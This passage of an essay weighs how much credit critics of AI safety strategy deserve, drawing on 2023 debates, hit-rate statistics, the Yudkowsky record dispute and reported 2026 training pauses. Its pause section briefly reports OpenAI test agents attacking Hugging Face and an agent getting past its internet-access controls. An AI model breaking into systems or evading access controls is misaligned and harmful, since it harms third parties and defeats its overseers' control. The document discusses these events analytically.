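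Other critics think every option is bad but still rank them. In autumn 2023 Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 per cent if companies built powerful AI soon. If it had been up to him, the world would have paused at once. He was less sure about a partial pause. He thought an American law against larger training runs would probably be good, even without signs of progress on enforcing it abroad, but that a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to overturn it and it did nothing to slow progress in hardware and algorithms. A legislator could have used this advice even though Karnofsky was unhappy with all the realistic choices.

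Unlike a critic who ranks the options, one who only objects to them all doesn't help anyone choose. Suppose a critic calls RSPs a fig leaf, regulation a gift to big companies, a pause naive and carrying on reckless, and never says which is least bad. If the four options have a 30, 40, 50 and 60 per cent chance of going badly, the critic's chance of being proved right depends entirely on which one the decision-makers choose. If they pick at random, that chance is 45 per cent, and the critic has done nothing to steer them towards the option with a 30 per cent chance. The separate claims could still be correct, and regulation may well turn out to favour big companies.

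We usually can't tell whether a single ranking was right, but a long series of rankings can be informative. Critic B, for example, objected to all 20 decisions. Suppose that in ten cases people took the option B disliked least, and three of those went badly. In the other ten they took the option B disliked most, and seven went badly. B's lowest ranking then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, so B's rankings are useful evidence even though B's objections are not.

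### Do critics owe an alternative?

The LessWrong commenter who joked about Anthropic's vague thresholds said it was "very much not my job" to propose criteria for safely building a technology that could end the world. The commenter argued that the people building it were morally obliged not to if they couldn't explain clearly why they weren't going to kill everyone.

There is a good case for taking critics seriously even when they reject every available option and propose no alternative. A passenger who sees a crack in an aircraft's wing should report it, and the airline shouldn't ignore the report because the passenger can't design a better wing. Finding a flaw is a different skill from fixing one. AI companies also have far more money, staff and private information than their critics, so requiring a plan with every objection would silence most outsiders. Gebru and her colleagues at DAIR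 wanted gig workers, artists and people who filter disturbing material for AI companies to have a say. Those people may know exactly how a product has hurt them without knowing how to draft a law.

The opposing argument is that somebody has to choose, and rejecting every option is also a choice. A legislator who hears that a bill has a 40 per cent chance of failing can't do much with this unless the critic thinks another bill would do better. Hubinger complained in 2023 that calls for a pause didn't ask for any particular policy, and argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it. One reader found this enraging and replied that companies should stop building bigger AIs and work out the rest later. People also disagree about whether not building AI is safe. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent, but thought that without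 AI the next hundred years would more likely than not end in mass death or severe decline.

Both arguments seem right, but about different claims. A critic who says only "this is unsafe" needs evidence of the danger but doesn't need to offer an alternative. Saying "you should have chosen differently" compares options, so a critic who says that has to name the better one. "Stop" is a sufficient answer, even without a detailed plan. The LessWrong commenter had in effect given that answer, since not building was the default when the builders couldn't show that they were safe.

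Critics can also offer something between an objection and a finished policy. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, a post published just before Britain's 2023 AI summit, covers priorities that companies can't deal with by themselves. According to a summary on the EA Forum, it suggests that independent actuaries could help decide which laboratories may keep operating, and that governments need a plan in case nobody can deal with the risks in time. A minister could have asked about either idea.

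### What the pauses of 2026 can test

In 2023 people could only guess how a pause would go, but there is now a little evidence. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

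In September, an OpenAI agent got past the controls on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" (inference means running a trained model) for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

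Company leaders also began asking for a slower pace. In his September essay, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators in the companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between governments. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed with him, as did Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

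Anyone who predicted in 2023 that no leading company would stop training voluntarily was wrong. But the letter asked all the key developers to stop together for at least six months, and they haven't done that, so the objection that such a pause is unworkable is still unresolved. OpenAI paused after its own agents had caused trouble, which is easier to justify to investors than stopping because of a danger that hasn't appeared yet.

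The objection that a pause helps rivals is becoming testable. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on the 30th. Both companies must have done most of the work before OpenAI's September pause, so these launches don't show that either gained from it. If OpenAI stays paused for months and falls well behind, the critics will have much better evidence. Their assumption that the most careful companies will be the ones to pause already looks doubtful, because the companies that paused in 2026 had just had accidents. Whether China would gain from a long American pause is still unknown.

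These pauses provide almost no evidence about a compute overhang. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, it rises by about 19 per cent over six months but by only 2 per cent over three weeks. OpenAI's rivals also went on training during the pauses. A real test would need a long pause across the whole industry. Even that might not settle the matter, because a long pause could reduce investment in chips, as one critic of the overhang argument has pointed out.

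Belrose's warning about safety research should be easier to check, because OpenAI's September pause covers evaluation as well as training, and safety researchers need to evaluate models. Someone could compare how much safety research OpenAI publishes before, during and after the pause, with Anthropic's output as a rough control. Barnett's fear that a pause would never end has not been tested. OpenAI's August pause did end, but he was thinking mainly of government bans, and no government has imposed one.

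The prediction that strong demands would alienate people has fared badly so far. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Its statement has 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the 2023 letter, although it asks for more. But signatories choose themselves, and Trump's remark suggests that the people with the power to impose a ban aren't persuaded.

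Part of DAIR's objection also looks weaker now. Gebru and her colleagues called the risks in the letter hypothetical, but METR found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, so the risk of AI systems acting far outside their instructions is no longer hypothetical, though the risk of extinction still is. Their view that responsibility belongs to the builders fits the attack well, since OpenAI built the agents and ran the test. Finding out whether talk of extinction drew attention away from exploited workers would take a careful count of hearings and laws.

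Yudkowsky's complaint that six months was too short looks right. Three and a half years after the letter, the heads of the two companies that had paused were still asking for more time. This evidence is indirect, since those years weren't a pause. He may also be wrong about needing 30 years.

People are arguing about OpenAI's current pause before its outcome is known, so now is a good time to collect objections. A critic who thinks the pause will help rivals could name a public index of model performance, predict OpenAI's rank on it six months after training resumes, and say what rank they would have expected without the pause.

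## How much credit a record of objections earns

Four objections are too few to establish a critic's true hit rate, meaning the share that would prove right over hundreds of similar objections. Even a critic who has been right three times out of four, which sounds like a good record, could have almost any true rate.

### Three right out of four

Statisticians describe this kind of uncertainty with a 95 per cent interval, a range worked out by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. The simplest textbook formula takes the observed rate and adds and subtracts a margin:

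0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 4)

This gives a range of 33 to 117 per cent, and nobody can be right 117 per cent of the time. The Wilson method works better for small samples. It keeps every possible true rate *p* that lies close enough to the observed one:

|0.75 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ 4)

The rates that pass range from about 30 to 95 per cent, so the critic may be wrong most of the time or hardly ever. The table shows the results of the same method for some records from the two worked counts, using the main verdicts.

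| Record | Right | Hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented critic | 3 of 4 | 75% | 30–95% |
| Invented critic with a longer record | 30 of 40 | 75% | 60–86% |
| Critics of OpenAI | 3 of 6 | 50% | 19–81% |
| Critics of RSPs, dated claims | 5 of 7 | 71% | 36–92% |
| Hoffman on OpenAI | 1 of 3 | 33% | 6–79% |
| Habryka on RSPs, dated claims | 2 of 4 | 50% | 15–85% |

The critics of RSPs have a higher hit rate, but the two groups' intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be luck. The intervals also don't account for the disputed verdicts or the objections nobody found, so the real uncertainty is larger.

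Forecasting researchers use far longer records. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). That is about 100 each. An expert who got 75 out of 100 right would have an interval of 66 to 82 per cent. Hardly any critic of AI safety strategy has 100 resolved objections.

A reader who has to decide now can start from the hit rate of critics in general and adjust it for each critic's own record. Suppose critics as a group are right half the time. The reader adds ten imaginary objections, five of them right, to each critic's real ones. A record of three right out of four becomes 8 out of 14, or 57 per cent, while 30 out of 40 becomes 35 out of 50, or 70 per cent. The choice of ten is a matter of judgement. A reader who thinks critics differ a lot in skill should use fewer imaginary objections, so that the real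 record counts for more.

### Several objections, one premise

All these calculations assume that the objections are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose a critic believes that AI companies will break any promise that costs them money. The critic therefore predicts that a certain company won't pause, won't pay for better security, won't publish embarrassing test results and won't let inspectors in. If the belief is true, all four predictions will probably come true, and if it's false, most of them will probably fail.

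Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If *n* objections have an average correlation of *r* with one another, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Four objections with a correlation of 0.8 count as 4 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.2, independent objections. A hundred with the same correlation would still count as only about 1.25. In practice nobody knows the correlation, but a judge can group objections by premise, score each group once, and report the hit rate with and without grouping. If ten people repeat an argument from the same blog post, their objections also belong in one group.

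Grouping can also help a critic, because four failed predictions that came from one false belief are closer to one mistake than to four.

### Forecasters who called the big one

Readers are most impressed by a critic who predicted something hardly anybody else expected. Denrell and Fang (2010) argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that a correct prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They derived this from a mathematical model of forecasting and then compared it with two laboratory experiments and a set of professional forecasts.

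The forecasts came from a Wall Street Journal survey in which roughly 50 economists predict figures such as unemployment and inflation every six months. According to *That guy who called the big one?*, a press account of the study, Denrell and Fang used the predictions from July 2002 to July 2005. They identified the economists with the best record on extreme outcomes and compared that record with the same economists' overall accuracy.

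In *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, an interview with Harvard Business Review, Denrell (2013) said that the economist who correctly predicted six extreme events, more than any other, had the worst overall accuracy. That economist's forecasts were off by 41.5 per cent on average, compared with 17.4 per cent for the others. Denrell also said that Sung Won Sohn came closest to the actual figures in the last survey and was one of the few to expect high inflation. Sohn credited a visit to a Californian company that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the previous two surveys, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

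The laboratory results were similar. People whose wild predictions came true were on average the worst predictors, but others remembered them for their successes.

An invented example shows how selection produces this result. Suppose five of every 100 events are extreme, and two forecasters see the same warning sign, which appears before 80 per cent of extreme events and 20 per cent of ordinary ones. In 100 events, the sign will appear before four extreme events and 19 ordinary ones. The careful forecaster notices that the sign usually precedes an ordinary event, never predicts an extreme one, and is right 95 times. The rash forecaster predicts an extreme event whenever the sign appears, and is right only 80 times. But anyone who looks for people who correctly predicted an extreme event will find only the rash forecaster, who has four famous successes.

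NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* similarly explains that extreme outcomes are rare, so people who use all the available information seldom predict them, while those who rely on gut instinct do so more often.

The evidence from the economists is fairly thin. A reviewer on the blog Daily Speculations complained that the study covered only three years, used data that were already old, and measured accuracy in a way he had never seen. He also wondered why it used those years. These are good reasons not to expect a gap as wide as 41.5 against 17.4 elsewhere, but the argument about selection doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

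This problem doesn't arise with every critic, however. If half of all decisions turned out badly, the careful forecaster would also warn whenever the sign appeared, and a successful warning would no longer distinguish the rash forecaster from the careful one. Counting all of a critic's objections also largely removes the problem, because the 19 false alarms then appear beside the four successes. A critic may also know something that others don't, as an employee who has seen a company's security might.

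Denrell goes further and says that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all, which seems too strong for warnings. The rash forecaster's alarm has a likelihood ratio of 4, so someone who knows how often it is false can use it to raise their estimate of the chance of an extreme event from 5 to 17 per cent. The careful forecaster's predictions never change, so they can't inform that estimate. A critic who said "17 per cent" instead of "this will happen" would be accurate and useful.

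### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

The most thorough public attempt to score one person's record in AI safety concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky. In spring 2022 he mocked forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions, for slowly approaching conclusions he thought they could have reached years earlier. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) compared him to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, won't say when it will come, and takes credit every time the market falls.

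Jotto999 set four conditions for a forecasting record. People must register their forecasts in advance, word them clearly enough that everyone will agree whether the event happened, give probabilities, and make enough forecasts to rule out a fluke or cherry-picking. In Jotto999's view, Yudkowsky had met none of these conditions, although he had made a few bets. Jotto999's post at first said that Yudkowsky had "claimed" a great record, but Jotto999 changed the word to "implied" after Daniel Kokotajlo, who also forecasts AI progress, objected that the quotations didn't show this.

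Yudkowsky replied that he had made at least one successful prediction. In April, when the Metaculus date for an early form of AGI moved about five years closer, he publicly asked what the forecast would look like in three more years. He said the question implied that the date would move again, and within a month it had moved about as far again. Eli Tyre answered that if the date had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. Another commenter, artifex, thought nearly everyone would have predicted such a move. The median Metaculus date for general AI was 2036 in July 2022, 2043 in September and later 2038, so within months it had shifted by about five years or more in both directions.

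Paul Christiano tried to grade some of Yudkowsky's older claims one by one. In 2008 Yudkowsky had debated the economist Robin Hanson about whether a small project might suddenly build an AI powerful enough to take over the world. Christiano thought Yudkowsky looked unusually good on whether AI would come from general methods, and that Hanson's forecast of some 300 years to human-level AI looked particularly crazy. But he thought nine people taking over the world with AI looked even less likely than in 2008, since AI projects now cost billions of dollars. Overall he preferred Yudkowsky's side, but he said arguments like this were fairly unproductive and mainly supported Jotto999's point that people should make real predictions.

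Oliver Habryka disagreed with Christiano about small teams because he recalled OpenAI having only about 30 people when it released GPT-2. Ten months later, Zack Davis counted 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view and said he had become less confident in it over the past year. Neither of them had registered a forecast, but the argument was specific enough for a later fact to lower Habryka's confidence.

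Rob Bensinger made the clearest case for using unscored statements. He agreed that Yudkowsky deserved no public credit for a prediction he hadn't clearly stated in advance. But Yudkowsky had said in December 2021 that he expected AGI well before 2050, and the Metaculus forecast later moved from 2052 to 2035. Bensinger thought this justified a very small change of opinion, and said nearly everything he knew came from such changes. He later complained that Jotto999 had promoted an attack on Yudkowsky's record that also relied on unscored statements. Jotto999 replied that when people claim to have anticipated events well, it is fair to point out their apparent mistakes, even without a score.

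The attack was *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, published in June 2022. He argued that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's near-certainty of extinction more weight than the estimates of other smart people who had thought about AI risk for a long time. He gave six examples:

- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to cause human extinction by default.
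- In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI beyond human ability, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In 2008 he was very confident that AI would leap ahead suddenly, in one place and with little computing power.
- In the early 2010s he treated incomplete arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive.
- In the mid-2010s he relied on a mathematical argument about rational agents that later critics found weak.
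- He had never publicly taken this mixed record into account.

Garfinkel regarded only the first two as clearly wrong. The third and fourth also share a premise, because the early arguments for AI risk mostly assumed a sudden leap. The list therefore has fewer independent items than it appears to, just as four successes from one belief earn little more credit than one.

He called the examples "cherry-picked" and wrote that a fuller survey would surely make Yudkowsky look better. In a footnote he said that cherry-picking is normally bad even when the writer admits it, but that he hoped it was fair when the subject was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes. He later explained that he had read old papers and mailing lists, formed an impression, and used the first examples that came to mind. He had meant to present them as the main beliefs behind each stage of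 Yudkowsky's career, but he wasn't sure he could defend that claim and didn't want to spend the time on a thorough accounting.

The two clear failures in the footnote are a good reply to someone who says that Yudkowsky is hardly ever wrong. But a list of failures, however long, cannot show how often he is wrong.

One reader asked what a record without cherry-picking would show, and whether anybody could list the successes. Someone answered that Yudkowsky had led the movement to take AI risk seriously when almost nobody was talking about it. Garfinkel gave Yudkowsky credit for this, but said that being early doesn't make someone's probabilities accurate. If someone in 2020 had put the chance of nuclear war within five years at 50 per cent, and others raised their much lower estimates after Russia invaded Ukraine, the first person might still have been overconfident.

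Richard Ngo strongly rejected Garfinkel's method. He thought the only reason nobody could write a similar post about most other researchers was that they had never made any big claims, and that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record. He agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but thought Yudkowsky was valuable mainly for showing people which ideas to take seriously. Garfinkel answered that people can admire an innovative thinker without adopting his probabilities.

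Both sides could keep finding examples. In the comments on Jotto999's post, one reader recalled that Yudkowsky had bought shares on 23 March 2020, the day the market reached its low for the year. Another found two bets on a public register, both of which Yudkowsky had lost. But in one of them he had staked 1 against his opponent's 20, so the bet was worth making if he had more than about a 5 per cent chance of winning, and losing it is very weak evidence about his judgement.

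Yudkowsky and Christiano managed to agree on one bet, about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at 16. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported scores at gold-medal level. If those results meet the terms, they favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, since he had thought them twice as likely. Christiano had expected the outcome to be mostly noise, and a ratio of 2 to 1 is weak evidence about who understands AI better.

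A random sample would be more informative than either side's examples. Somebody could draw 50 predictions at random from everything Yudkowsky published in certain years and have two people who disagree about him judge each one. A language model could make the initial judgments, as in Karpathy's experiment with Hacker News. If half of the 50 proved right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for his accuracy would be 37 to 63 per cent. The judges would also need to record what other people expected at the time, because he deserves little credit for predictions that everybody made.

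Jotto999's conditions are a good standard for anyone who boasts about a record. They are too strict for deciding which old objections to read, since hardly any of the 29 claims in the two worked counts came with a probability.

### Crediting the person, the argument or the mechanism

In 2023 Habryka doubted that the security requirements in Anthropic's policy would ever make the company stop. This objection was scored as correct in the worked count, but how much it's worth depends on what is being credited.

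A reader who credits the person adds one success to Habryka's record, bringing it to two out of four. The interval is 15 to 85 per cent, so this record gives little reason to trust him more on an unrelated subject such as chip exports. Crediting people is still useful for a reader who has only an hour and can't assess the arguments. Garfinkel thinks that people, particularly non-experts, should form their views partly from the arguments and partly by deferring to others.

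Ngo suggested crediting people for how well the policies they recommended would have worked, because a person can predict events accurately and still give bad advice. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that this would be a better measure if anyone could apply it, but thought doing so would be extremely hard. People also state far more beliefs than policies, so there are more beliefs to check.

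A reader can instead credit the argument, which here is roughly that a company able to rewrite its own policy won't let the policy stop it. Someone who has never heard of Habryka can apply this to another company's promises. To check how reliable the argument is, a collector would look at many such promises and count how many the companies kept once doing so went against their interests. Neither Habryka's other opinions nor the number of people who made the same argument would affect that count.

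A judge who credits the mechanism asks whether events followed the course the critic described. Habryka expected companies to avoid real commitments, but on the main reading Anthropic made one and later withdrew it. A strict judge would therefore say he was right for the wrong reason. The prediction he recalls making about Anthropic's security thresholds fits events much better, and a dated record of it could earn him full credit.

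If companies avoid making real commitments, a critic should read the next policy closely for loopholes. If they make real commitments and later withdraw them, close reading won't help much, and the critic should ask for something that makes withdrawal harder, such as a notice period or the consent of an outside body. A funder choosing what to demand from a company should therefore put most weight on the mechanism, even though it is the hardest of the three to judge.

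### When a warning is worth checking

A critic who is rarely right may still deserve a hearing if enough is at stake. Suppose a funder is about to support a project worth $2 million, and a critic warns that it will cause serious harm. Such critics are right 5 per cent of the time. If this one is right, going ahead will do $10 million more harm than good. The funder can pay $20,000 for a check that has a 50 per cent chance of catching a real problem and a 2 per cent chance of stopping a sound project.

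| | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | 5% × 50% × $10 million | $250,000 |
| Cost of the check | | −$20,000 |
| Sound projects wrongly stopped | 95% × 2% × $2 million | −$38,000 |
| Total | | $192,000 |

The check is well worth paying for, and would still be worth it if such critics were right only a little more than 1 per cent of the time. But cancelling the project on the critic's word alone would be a mistake, because on average it would prevent $500,000 of harm and lose $1.9 million in good work. The funder should cancel without checking only if such critics are right more than one time in six.

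Thirty such warnings would cost $600,000 to check, and one or two of them would probably be right. If the funder has time to check only ten, the critics' hit rates matter more, as do the size of the harm and the price of each check. Warnings that share a premise may need only one check between them.

Critics can abuse this arithmetic by claiming that the harm would be enormous. If a critic says that a decision could kill everyone, almost any probability seems to justify almost any expense. The funder should therefore estimate the harm independently and ask whether the proposed check could find the problem, because a check with no chance of finding it is worth nothing, however large the harm.

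False alarms also do harm beyond any single project. Garfinkel worried that exaggerated estimates of AI risk would make people neglect other dangers, leave them anxious and alienated, and put off potential recruits. Shah gave an example of the first problem. If AI is 99.99 per cent certain to kill everyone, work to prevent an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000, so its value falls by a factor of 10,000. If the chance is below 50 per cent, the value falls by less than half. Shah had the 99.99 per cent figure only second-hand, as an estimate of Yudkowsky's view, and became less sure of it when Bensinger questioned it. But a funder who adopted it would stop paying for nearly all work on preventing such pandemics. To do that on one person's word, the funder would need that person to have a much better record than anyone in this dispute has.
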